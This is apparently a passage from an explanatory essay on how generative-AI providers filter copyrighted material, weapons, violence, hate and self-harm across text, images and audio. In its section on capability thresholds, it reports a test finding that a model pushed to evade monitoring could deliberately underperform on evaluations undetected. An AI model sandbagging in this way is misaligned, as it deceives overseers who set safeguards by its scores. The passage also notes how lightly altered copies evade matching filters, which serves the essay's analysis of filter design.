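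A recorded song normally involves two copyrights with different owners, one in the composition and one in the recording. A wedding band that plays "Daddy Cool" uses only the composition. Under US law, a new recording that only imitates an older one, however closely, doesn't infringe the copyright in the older recording, though it may infringe the copyright in the composition. Music generators normally synthesize new sound, which is probably one reason the American record companies concentrate on how Suno trained its models.

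Copyright generally doesn't cover style, because a style is closer to an idea than to a particular work. If it did, the first pointillist could have stopped others from painting in dots of pure color. Copyright doesn't cover the sound of a voice either, because nobody wrote or composed it, so a singer who objects to an imitation has to rely on likeness rights.

### Matching words, pictures and sound

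A verbatim filter for text looks for long runs of identical words. Suppose the filter indexes every run of 12 consecutive words in the books it protects. A copied passage of 300 words contains 289 such runs. If the model changes one word in the middle, 12 runs no longer match but the other 277 still do, so the filter catches the copy. If the model changes every tenth word, no run matches and the filter misses the copy, as it would also miss a translation.

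In a filter that checks for copied text, the number of consecutive words that counts as a match matters as much as the threshold does in a classifier. Twelve words may be a routine sentence in a news report but the whole chorus of a song. Requiring fewer words for lyrics would catch more choruses, but it would also flag people who happen to write "I will always love you" in a letter. GitHub's coding assistant compares a longer run, about 150 characters of suggested code, with public code and lets customers choose whether to block matches.

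Blocking the names of characters and artists takes less computing power because the software checks only the prompt. Like a list of real people's names, it misses descriptions, such as "a cheerful plumber with a moustache, a red cap and blue overalls." It also blocks a character's name even when the copyright has expired. The Mickey Mouse of the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie* has been free of copyright in the United States since January 2024, but later versions have not.

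To catch characters that users describe without naming, a provider has to check the finished image. Software can convert the image into a list of numbers and compare it with lists made from known images of the character, using cosine similarity as in speaker verification. This works tolerably for plain copies, but parodies also score high.

The usual tool for music is audio fingerprinting, which Shazam made familiar. In the method Shazam's Avery Wang published in 2003, the software charts the frequencies in a recording over time, keeps only the strongest peaks, and pairs each peak with others nearby. If a peak at 440 hertz comes half a second before one at 660 hertz, the software stores the pair as (440, 660, 0.5), along with its position in the song. When a clip shares many pairs with a stored song, in the same order and spacing, it almost certainly comes from that recording, even if people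 are talking over it.

If another singer records the tune a semitone higher, with every note lasting 10% longer, the pair becomes roughly (466, 699, 0.55). That is a different entry in the index, and nearly every other pair changes too, so the software finds no match. A generated imitation usually goes undetected for the same reason. To detect it, the software must compare something that doesn't depend on key, speed or singer, such as the steps between successive notes. The step from 440 to 660 hertz is seven semitones, and so is the step from 466 to 699. But many unrelated songs share short sequences of steps, so melody matching produces more false alarms.

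Fingerprinting is therefore most useful for recordings that users upload. For generated songs, a provider needs to match lyrics and melodies as well.

### Lyrics: GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, a German society that licenses music for more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. In November 2025 a Munich court largely ruled in its favor. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the judges found that ChatGPT's 4 and 4o models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and held that this storage was itself a reproduction. They also found that the chatbot's answers infringed copyright. They ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

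According to the law firm MME (2026), the court rejected one of GEMA's arguments, that ChatGPT violated the songwriters' personal rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case is now before Munich's Higher Regional Court.

Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court recognized how hard it is to remove training data from a finished model but still required the provider to prevent further infringement. The firm suggests combining internal guidelines, blocking filters, licences and retraining. A lyric filter would deal with the chatbot's answers but not with the court's finding that the provider has copies of the songs on its German servers.

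The most contested part of the Munich ruling is whether a model "contains" a work. Supporters argue that a file is a copy if a machine can reliably reproduce the song from it, whatever its format. Opponents argue that training leaves behind statistical patterns, and that only a model's output can copy anything. A week earlier, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it didn't store the works it was trained on. *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a post on the academic blog TechnoLlama, describes parts of the Munich reasoning as helpful and others as unconvincing. If the ruling survives the appeal, providers selling in Germany will have a strong reason to buy licences, which GEMA has offered to AI companies since September 2024.

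### Characters: the film studios v. Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. They claim that Midjourney infringed their copyrights by copying their characters in training and by distributing copies of them to subscribers, according to *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026). The court hasn't yet decided whether Midjourney infringed the copyrights.

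Midjourney argues that its training is fair use and that its users are responsible for any infringement. In its answer to the complaint, it also says that dozens of its subscribers have Disney or Universal email addresses, according to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025). Those subscriptions don't show that the pictures are lawful.

In July 2026 Midjourney asked the judge to reject the claim that it is liable for what its users do, arguing that under Supreme Court precedent an online service isn't liable just because some customers use it to infringe (MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026)). The studios replied that the Court's March ruling concerned internet service providers and still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI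 Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). Even if Midjourney wins on this point, it must still answer the claim that it made and distributed copies itself. That claim seems harder to defeat, because Midjourney's model generates the images itself, whereas an internet provider only carries files that other people made.

The two sides have also fought over evidence. In June the court refused to make the studios reveal prompts that hadn't produced the images in their complaint. Those prompts would have helped show how often the model draws a studio's character when someone tries to make it. Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown* says that Midjourney did get limited access to studio documents about market harm, technological safeguards and the scope of the order the studios want. In September the court approved a procedure requiring Midjourney to copy the training data for versions 4 through 8 into storage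 that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

The court in the studios' case has not yet ordered Midjourney to change its filters. The studios pointed out in their complaint that the company already blocks violence and nudity, which shows that it can block pictures when it chooses to. But characters are harder to block, because blood looks much the same in every picture, whereas a character filter needs reference images of thousands of characters and a record of who owns each one, in which countries, and until when.

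Film Pro's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей* reports that the start-up VN.ai tested 15 popular models, and every one produced a protected character at least once without the user naming it. Midjourney v8.1 did so most often. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 improved markedly after the studios sent the company formal demands, so copyright owners can sometimes get better filters without waiting for a court ruling. VN.ai sells copyright checks, so it benefits from alarming results. It also found that 37% of text prompts to Midjourney led to "brand safety" violations, such as pictures of a famous character taking drugs, some of which could be lawful parody.

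Contracts also affect who bears the risk. OpenAI promises to cover business customers if someone sues them because its output infringes intellectual property. The promise doesn't apply if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant filters, knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, or modified it. For example, it probably wouldn't cover a design agency that asked for "Darth Vader, but slightly different", because the agency should have known that the output was likely to infringe.

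### Music: Suno and Udio

The three major record companies sued the music generators Suno and Udio in June 2024, alleging mass copying of their recordings. Some of the companies have since settled and agreed to license their music.

| Record company | Udio | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Settled, October 2025 | Still suing; second suit filed September 2026 |
| Warner | Settled, November 2025 | Settled, November 2025 |
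| Sony | Suit still active in April 2026 | Still suing; second suit filed September 2026 |

Universal's settlement with Udio included a payment and licences for a new platform, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*. The deal also limits how Udio distributes the music people generate, according to *Universal Music Group and music generator Udio struck a deal*. According to the law firm CMS, Warner's agreement with Suno lets Suno train future models on licensed Warner music and introduces paid downloads, and Warner promises its artists "full control" over the use of their identities and catalogues.

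Under these licences, a provider whose filters used to block every artist's name now needs a record of which artists have agreed to which uses, because a singer may license her recordings for training but refuse to allow generated songs that sound like her. Keeping generated music on the platform also limits the harm when a filter misses a close copy, since users can't easily upload it to Spotify.

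A company that licenses only some music can still face copyright claims. On September 18, 2026, Universal and Sony filed another complaint against Suno, over 60,202 recordings (PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026)). They argue that Suno indirectly trained its v6 models on unlicensed music (Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026)). Suno says it used licensed material, its users' creations and its own work. If those creations came from earlier models trained on unlicensed recordings, both descriptions could be accurate. The labels want up to $9 billion (Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026)), which is roughly 60,202 times the US maximum of $150,000 per work.

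In November, groups that hold rights to songs by Elvis Presley and Eminem also sued Suno (Chen, 2026, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*). By the end of that month, Suno faced nine music copyright cases in three US federal courts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*.

The most useful decision for anyone designing a music filter comes from Germany, where GEMA also sued Suno over six compositions, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5." The same Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favor on July 31, 2026. GEMA's testers had entered the original lyrics, the title and a general style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices," but no melody. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026) records how many times they submitted each prompt, from 4 for "Mambo No. 5" to 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht." Suno returns two songs per prompt, so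 the closest match to "Atemlos" could be the best of 352. GEMA says other results also infringed, but the tests don't establish how often an ordinary user would get a copy.

Suno argued that GEMA's prompts were mainly responsible for the outputs. The court held Suno responsible because the prompts were too simple to control the specific music that came out. It also counted recognizable adaptations as infringement (SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026)). A fingerprint filter that finds only copied recordings would therefore miss much of what the court prohibited.

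A text filter could have stopped all of these tests before Suno generated any sound, because each prompt contained the original lyrics. GEMA says Suno's safeguards weren't in place when GEMA sued. A text filter would still miss a prompt with new lyrics that happens to produce the original tune, so the provider also needs to check melodies. The judgment isn't final, and in September Suno was considering an appeal, according to *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026).

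### Sora 2 and permission in advance

When OpenAI launched Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, it blocked videos of real people who hadn't opted in but let users generate copyrighted characters unless the owner objected. Videos of cartoon characters soon filled the app. Three days after the launch, Sam Altman promised owners more detailed control over their characters, closer to the opt-in rule for faces, and users began getting refusals for requests that had worked earlier that week.

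Even after the change, CODA, a trade body for Japanese publishers and animation studios, demanded on October 27 that OpenAI stop training on its members' work without permission. It argued that Japanese law generally requires prior permission, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese site that records such disputes. OpenAI's system card for Sora 2 gives no test results for copyrighted characters, so outsiders can't tell how well either version of the rule worked.

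In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI ended the partnership after it closed Sora in 2026 (Yang, 2026, *消息称 OpenAI 计划"复活"Sora*). Disney has since agreed to let TikTok's users work with material from hundreds of its films and shows (Bi, 2026, *Sora关门、TikTok开门*). A large rights owner can apparently give permission to millions of people at once if it accepts the terms.

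One argument for requiring permission is that an opt-out rule, as with faces, leaves owners to contact every AI company themselves. Disney has the staff to do that, but someone who draws a webcomic in the evenings doesn't. Another is that owners have little to sell if a provider may use their characters for free until told otherwise.

For uses that don't legally need permission, removing material on request is better than requiring consent first. In 1989 the rap group 2 Live Crew asked to parody Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman," and the publisher refused. The group released its version anyway, and in 1994 the US Supreme Court held that a commercial parody can be fair use. A generator that required the publisher's consent would have blocked the parody. Under the same rule, a publisher could refuse any critic who wanted to quote a bad sentence, and many older works couldn't be used at all because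 nobody can find their owners to ask.

I think a provider should use different defaults for different requests. It can require permission for a plain depiction of a character, such as Elsa from *Frozen* waving on a birthday card, where a licence is a realistic option. It can allow short quotations and recognizable parody, and remove them if the owner makes a good case and the user has had a chance to reply. The chat model would have to judge from the conversation whether a request is a parody. It will sometimes be wrong, but a similarity score can't distinguish a parody from a plain depiction.

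### "In the style of" a living artist

Suppose a famous living singer also paints and publishes poems, and a user asks for something in her style.

Most text products will write a poem in a particular poet's style if a user asks for one. Copyright does not protect stylistic traits such as short lines or frequent references to weather. The remaining risk is that the model reproduces one of the poet's own poems, which a verbatim filter can check for. Because poems are short, the provider should set the filter to flag a shorter run of matching words than it would for novels.

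Providers differ on whether users can generate a painting in a particular artist's style. In March 2025 OpenAI said that it blocked the styles of individual living artists but allowed broader studio styles (Axios, *ChatGPT's new image generator blurs copyright lines*, 2025). Copyright law doesn't require that distinction. The rule doesn't protect the style of Picasso, who died in 1973, even though much of his work is still under copyright in Europe. It is better understood as a courtesy to artists who still have to sell their work. The rule is awkward to apply to studios because a studio's style can come largely from one living artist. Studio Ghibli's look owes a great deal to Hayao Miyazaki, who was alive when millions of people turned their photos into Ghibli-style pictures.

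The rule was also applied inconsistently at first. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* found that requests for Ghibli-style images sometimes triggered a copyright warning and sometimes worked. OpenAI's September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has no test category for artists' styles, so there is no published error rate for the current product.

A request for a song in a particular singer's style is the hardest to handle because most people will expect the result to sound like her. The provider has to check the lyrics and melody against her songs and make sure the synthetic voice doesn't imitate hers. Copyright may not protect her voice. Jason Isbell and other musicians are suing Suno over publicity rights and under an Illinois law on biometric data, without making any copyright claims.

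For pictures and music, the provider can replace the artist's name with a description before generation. For example, "a slow piano ballad with brushed drums and a low, breathy voice" gives the user the genre and mood. The provider should probably leave out the description of the voice if fans would recognize the singer from it.

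## Separating instructions from depictions of weapons, violence, hate and self-harm

When an output involves weapons, violence, hate or self-harm, a provider has to judge what it would help someone do and how it would affect the people who see or hear it.

Text policies on weapons, violence, hate and self-harm mainly prohibit instructions and encouragement, and allow most description. Image policies mainly prohibit graphic depiction. For example, a chatbot can explain how a bolt-action rifle works but should refuse to explain how to build an untraceable one. An image generator can draw the rifle but should refuse to show a close-up of a gunshot wound to someone's face.

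Microsoft's severity scales follow this division closely. Its filter can score content in every modality as 0, 2, 4 or 6, which makes the scores easy to compare.

| Content | Text | Image | Image with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and target shooting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guns | 0 for technical specifications | 2 for guns on display | 0 for technical specifications |
| A historical genocide, without praise | 4 | 4 | 4 |
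| Planning an attack | 6 | Not listed | 6 |
| Advice on how to self-harm | 4 | Not listed | 4 |
| Instructions for suicide | 6 | Not listed | 6 |

The image scale has no entry for plans or instructions. Both return in the scale for images with text.

### Conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction

OpenAI's usage policy covers every kind of weapon in one line, which bans "weapons development, procurement, or use," including conventional weapons and CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive). Google's guidelines for Gemini are about as brief, giving "guides for building weapons" as an example of a dangerous activity. Anthropic's usage policy has a much longer list.

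Read literally, this line in OpenAI's policy would stop a sport shooter from asking which shotgun to buy, though the internal rules are presumably narrower. OpenAI can also approve exceptions for particular partners, and gives national security and law enforcement as examples.

The one-line rule also obscures how much filters need to vary in strictness. Millions of people own guns legally, libraries have books on how they work, and one person can do only limited damage with a gun. A text filter can therefore allow questions about the history, mechanism, maintenance and law of firearms. It can block requests for help with illegally building or converting a weapon, evading a background check, or attacking someone.

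A biological weapon could kill many thousands of people and has no legitimate private use. A filter for questions about pathogens might therefore be justified even if it wrongly refused a thousand biology students for every dangerous request it stopped, though that error rate would be unreasonable for questions about pocket knives. For this reason, filters for chemical and biological weapons often also cover laboratory questions that are nearly always innocent.

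OpenAI's system for measuring dangerous capabilities tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It has no separate threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons, although they are as destructive as biological and chemical ones. This is probably because governments guard nuclear material closely, so information is a smaller part of what a would-be bomb maker lacks. OpenAI's usage policy still bans requests for help with nuclear and radiological weapons.

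### Why the strictest filters follow the model's ability

A language model that provides no more than a school textbook adds little to what a poisoner could find alone. The danger grows when a model can correct a beginner's mistakes and adapt a plan as an expert would. A strict filter hinders doctors and researchers, which is hard to justify when the model is weak. OpenAI and Anthropic both decide how strict to be partly by testing what their models can do.

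OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. In biology, High means the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High capability in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In July 2026, it treated all three GPT-5.6 models the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers separate tests for High and Critical biological capability.

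Anthropic also has two levels. CB-1 roughly means serious help for people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 means help with new weapons that could do far more damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2, and the company set its biological safeguards accordingly.

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which covers the current version, Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A vaccine laboratory using Mythos can therefore get a different answer to the same question than a member of the public using Fable.

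The handling of blocked queries shows even more clearly that the filter depends on how capable the model is. Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, says that queries on some topics would be answered by Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model for which topics too risky for the strongest model were not necessarily too risky.

Anthropic tuned these filters cautiously and said they would sometimes catch harmless requests. On average they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers all the topics, not only biology, so a biologist could trigger them every day.

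Two months later, Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). If the filter still caught every dangerous request, at least 85% of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. The cut could have come from a better classifier or a narrower rule, but only a better classifier would reduce false alarms without letting more risky questions through.

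OpenAI instead trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from people its systems have flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Honest researchers do not have to apply for access, as they do under Anthropic's approach, but OpenAI's approach depends on recognizing dangerous users.

Linking filters to capability works only if the capability tests are accurate. When OpenAI's testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, though OpenAI found it better aligned overall than its predecessor. A low score is weaker evidence of safety when a model can do this, which is a good reason to apply the safeguards before a model clearly crosses the threshold.

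The safeguards combine the usual trained refusals, automated monitoring and human review. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, praised OpenAI's safeguards, which can include contacting the police in extreme cases, but added that the real test would be how they perform.

*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an independent assessment in the fall of 2026 of several versions of the model, some with the surrounding biological classifiers switched off. One early version without those classifiers rarely refused a set of hazardous requests that comparable versions of earlier models had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. All versions with the full production safeguards also refused them all.

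The classifiers would have protected the public even if nobody had noticed the weak layer. But a company that tested only the finished product would have seen a perfect refusal rate and missed that a single layer produced nearly all the refusals.

These safeguards now depend on outside rules as well as the companies' own promises. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

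### Instructions inside a picture

The contrast between text and images was easier to defend when image generators garbled their labels and so couldn't produce a usable set of instructions. In April 2026 OpenAI described ChatGPT Images 2.0 as much better at dense text and knowledge of the world, and version 2.5 improved the accuracy and layout of infographics.

For version 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert reviewed the results and found a few accurate enough to be potentially helpful. In response, OpenAI treated the model as if it were High in biology and wrote a version of its biological policy for images.

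For version 2.5, released in September, OpenAI used a different test. It took the questions it uses to measure language models' abilities in biology and cybersecurity and had the image model answer them inside a picture. Each picture had to contain a visible reasoning area and a final answer, and OpenAI graded only the answer. The reasoning area probably matters because models tend to do better on hard questions when they can write out intermediate steps, and an image model has nowhere else to write them.

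Neither of the two models in version 2.5 reached the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI applied the image-specific biological filter anyway.

An expert found risky pictures from the older model while the newer one stayed below the threshold, but the two tests measure different things. A model that does poorly on a long exam can still draw a poster accurate enough to help with a step. In version 2.0's thinking mode, the system can also search the web and plan the picture first, so a test of the image model's knowledge could underestimate what the complete product can produce. For that reason, OpenAI's precaution seems right, even though the filter will sometimes block a harmless biology poster.

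There is little evidence of how well the filter works. OpenAI tested the version 2.0 monitor on 772 images and reported recall and precision comparable to those of its text filters, without giving either number. It described all 772 as falling into the biological risk category. If that means every image broke the rules, OpenAI could measure recall but not precision, because there were no harmless images to flag by mistake. The set probably included some acceptable biology images, but outsiders can't tell how many.

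Testing version 2.5 for cybersecurity risks made sense because anyone can extract computer code from an image with ordinary text-recognition software. The concern is less obvious for images because a picture of code can't run, and OpenAI gave a similar reason for not treating version 2.0 as a meaningful cyber risk.

A provider has to check a picture as a whole as well as apply the text rules to its words, because arrows and the order of panels can convey information that isn't in the words.

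### Instructions read aloud

Reading instructions aloud doesn't change what they help someone do, so an audio policy can use the same rule as a text policy. A listener can record a long procedure or ask to hear it again, so the fact that speech is harder to follow than text is a poor reason to relax the rule.

The dangerous knowledge in a voice system may come from a model other than the voice model, so a company that tests only the voice model could miss it. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-Live models could not plausibly be High in any tracked area by themselves. But they can pass difficult questions to OpenAI's flagship models, whose safeguards apply to those answers.

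The monitors that can end a GPT-Live call also watch for potentially harmful conversations about biology or chemistry. People who repeatedly abuse the service may get a degraded version of it.

A voice adds more to encouragement than to instructions. "You should teach him a lesson" is vague on a screen, but it could have much more influence when spoken in a warm, familiar voice, late at night, to someone who has complained about a neighbor for an hour. The written rule against encouraging violence covers both text and speech, but reviewers should listen to recordings before deciding borderline cases.

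### How context changes violence, hate and extremism

Some rules on violence and hate can be applied with little context. Google doesn't want Gemini to call for people to be attacked, injured or killed, or to suggest that a protected group is less than human, for example by comparing its members to animals. These outputs are harmful because of what they urge or assert, so the rules apply equally to an essay, a poster and a song.

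Most requests about violence are for depictions rather than instructions, so their purpose matters. Google's guidelines rule out "sensational, shocking or gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional," but both they and Google's usage policy allow for context. A report on a massacre, for example, may need to depict violence that would be gratuitous in an advertisement.

Microsoft's text scale shows how much the setting can change a rating. On the full scale from 0 to 7, Nazi symbols in films, games or costumes are at level 2, historical facts and artifacts from Nazi Germany at level 3, and modern merchandise with Nazi symbols at level 5. A museum's online shop that sells a book about Nazi history or artifacts could easily be mistaken for a seller of modern Nazi merchandise.

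A text filter can usually find some of the context for a depiction in the text itself. For example, a sentence that quotes a slur often also mentions the historian who is quoting it. A picture may contain no such context. The same photograph of a rally can illustrate a school lesson or a recruitment post, and a classifier that receives only the photograph has to give both the same score.

Hindus, Buddhists and Jains used the swastika for many centuries before the Nazis adopted it, and it still often appears on Indian wedding invitations. Microsoft's text scale puts mentions of the religious symbol at level 1, but the published image scale has no entry for it. A policy for image models should include examples of both the religious and the Nazi swastika, along with the colors, borders and objects that usually distinguish them.

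A caption adds context to an image, but this helps only if the classifier interprets it correctly. In one of Microsoft's examples, an ordinary photo shows a person with Parkinson's disease, and the caption jokes about someone who repeatedly adds and removes a friend online. The combination mocks the person's tremor, although neither part is hateful alone, and Microsoft rates it at the second-highest of its four levels.

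Another of Microsoft's examples, which it puts at the highest level for hate, is less convincing. It is a call never to forget that everything Hitler did in Germany was legal, with his photograph in place of his name. Martin Luther King Jr. wrote almost the same sentence in his 1963 letter from Birmingham jail, to argue that people sometimes have a duty to break unjust laws. An extremist could post the line as praise, but a filter that always treats it as praise would also block King's letter.

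The definitions can also be ambiguous. Microsoft's four-level scale for images with text lists slurs quoted directly in research papers, dictionaries or the media at both the second and third levels. A dictionary publisher that blocks content from the third level up couldn't tell from the guide whether its own entries for slurs would be blocked.

The monitor of an image generator has the user's prompt as well as the image, and the prompt may explain that a picture of swastika flags is for a museum panel. But the user may be lying, and the saved picture doesn't include the explanation. A paragraph of history usually still has its dates and narrator when people share it, while a realistic picture of an atrocity can start circulating as a real photograph within minutes. Image rules should therefore be stricter than text rules, even when the prompt is sincere.

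Depictions of recent events need the most caution. Google bars inaccurate news about ongoing violence when it could endanger people. An invented photo of a burning hospital in a current war could cause panic or revenge attacks, while an invented picture of a medieval siege would mislead few people about anything urgent.

ChatGPT Images 2.5's perfect score on extremism in OpenAI's test is weak evidence, because the test may have used only 39 prompts, a number consistent with the published percentages. With 39 prompts, a system that fails 7% of the time would still get a perfect score in about one of every 17 tests.

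A reviewer listening to audio can hear from the tone that an apparently neutral sentence is a sneer, or that a violent one is a joke between friends. But tone isn't always enough. A recording of an actor delivering a dictator's speech to a cheering crowd could be a film scene or propaganda.

Music can be extremist without any words. German law bans public use of the Nazi party's anthem, the "Horst Wessel Song," even when only the tune is played. The law has exceptions for art, research, teaching and reporting on history, so identifying the melody, even perfectly, isn't enough to determine whether a particular recording is legal.

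### Self-harm

A policy on self-harm has to keep the model from telling vulnerable people how to hurt themselves or encouraging them to do it. It also has to keep the model from responding with only a refusal when such a person discloses something they may never have told anyone.

OpenAI bans promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and Google bars instructions for all three. Neither rule stops a person from describing how they feel, asking how to help a friend or reading about the causes of suicide. A model can also help a novelist write about a character's suicide and its effect on the family without supplying a method, which the scene rarely needs.

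A severity score alone is a bad guide to how a product should respond. On Microsoft's text scale, the example for level 3 is a person who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's death and asks for advice. On the shorter scale, this example scores 2, the same as a sentence about Oedipus blinding himself. A developer who blocked everything scored 2 or higher would block both the request for advice and the sentence about Oedipus.

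The filter should therefore have options besides blocking. When a conversation gets a high score, the filter can send it to a model trained for these situations, add the number of a crisis line or alert a human team. The response should never include the method of self-harm.

Rules for images focus on what is visible. Microsoft gives its highest image rating to self-harm in progress and explicit pictures of suicide, and a 2 to healing injuries and emaciated people. Pictures of emaciated people include a famine photograph, a cancer patient's portrait and an image shared to encourage starvation, which may all look much alike. An image generator can use the prompt to tell some of these apart. When it can't, refusing to draw realistic wounds or extreme thinness does little to limit its usefulness, because it can still illustrate recovery through a conversation, a hospital garden or a support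 group.

In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, the self-harm failure rate was about 1.1%, probably three pictures out of 265, so one or two more or fewer failures would change the rate noticeably.

Conversations are harder to evaluate than pictures because risk may build up over many messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes tests in which simulated users hold difficult conversations about mental health. These tests suit the problem better than grading one reply at a time, though a simulated user can't show whether a real person felt better afterward.

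A spoken answer may need a different format even when the advice is the same. A caller may not remember a telephone number, so GPT-Live can show support resources as text on the screen. Ending the call makes sense when someone is seeking help with a weapon. A caller in a suicidal crisis could feel hung up on, so a provider should keep that caller connected where it can and offer a way to reach a person. OpenAI's description doesn't specify which risks lead to which response.

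IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's voice tests covered self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance on AI. One set of tests used recordings from people who had agreed to share their conversations. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and the system it replaced scored 0.88, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI chose cases that the older system had handled badly, so neither score measures performance in ordinary calls.

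These tests may also have missed what a speaker's voice conveys beyond the words. OpenAI transcribed the shared recordings before generating and grading the replies, and its account doesn't make clear whether the model also heard them. For a second set, it wrote prompts and converted them to speech. A synthetic voice may read "I'm fine, really" without the pause or shaking breath from which a friend would know it was untrue.

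Rules on several of these subjects are stricter for minors. OpenAI bans exposing anyone under 18 to graphic violence or graphic self-harm, and bans violent roleplay involving minors. It also prohibits encouraging minors to diet or exercise in unhealthy ways, shaming their bodies, or promoting dangerous challenges. A model might give a demanding exercise plan to an adult training for a marathon, but it should answer a 14-year-old who wants to lose weight quickly more gently and perhaps suggest talking to a doctor.

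The form of the output matters especially for dangerous challenges. A written warning can explain the injury a stunt causes, but a video of smiling teenagers doing the stunt demonstrates it and makes it look fun, regardless of the caption.

### The Second Battle of Ypres

At the Second Battle of Ypres in April 1915, German troops released poison gas against French and Algerian soldiers in Belgium. It was the first large gas attack on the Western Front. A teacher preparing a lesson on the attack might ask for text, images and audio, and most of the rules above would apply to those requests. The table shows how, though individual products will differ.

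| Subject | Text | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack | Allowed, including what the soldiers suffered | Allowed: the cloud, the trenches, men running. Refused: close-ups of the dying | Allowed as narration. Long, realistic sounds of choking probably refused |
| The gas | Allowed: its history, its medical effects and the treaties against it. Refused: how to make or release it | Allowed: a map of the front. Refused: a diagram that works as instructions | Same as text |
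| Wartime propaganda | Allowed: quoting and explaining it. Refused: a fresh attack on Germans today | A clearly historical poster may be allowed. A modern one showing Germans as apes refused | Allowed: an excerpt with commentary. Refused: a new speech urging violence against a living group |
| A soldier's despair | Allowed: a letter home, without a method | Allowed: a man alone in a trench. Refused: graphic self-injury | Allowed: an actor's reading. A caller speaking about himself needs support |

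Words and pictures differ most in the first row. Wilfred Owen's poem "Dulce et Decorum Est" describes in horrible detail a man dying from gas, and British schoolchildren read it in class. A realistic picture that followed the poem line by line would be too graphic for most image products, and Midjourney would refuse it because of the blood alone.

A strict reading of OpenAI's ban on exposing minors to graphic violence could keep a 15-year-old from discussing the poem for her homework. A provider can avoid this by letting the model explain the poem and the attack in measured language, without adding gore.

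In the second row, the model can describe what happened to the soldiers' lungs, because a doctor or a reader needs that to understand the attack. It should stop when the user moves from asking about the 1915 attack to asking how someone could repeat it, which can happen gradually over a long conversation.

The propaganda poster is the hardest request to judge. Posters from the war did portray the enemy as a beast, and students learn from looking at them. A new poster has less educational value than an original from an archive, and it can circulate as a sincere insult. A good answer would be to describe the period's posters, point the teacher to a museum's collection and offer to draw a classroom scene in which students examine one.

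The soldier's letter could change category halfway through a voice call. A user might ask for help reading it aloud for a school play, and the model should help. If he then pauses and says that he feels the same way as the soldier, the filter may detect almost nothing new in the transcript, but the model should stop rehearsing and ask whether he is safe.

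## Measuring what the filters miss and what they wrongly block

The Ypres lesson could also be used as a test. An image filter should allow a map of the front and refuse a diagram for releasing gas, so a tester who submits both requests knows the right answers. A provider needs a few hundred such requests for every category in every modality.

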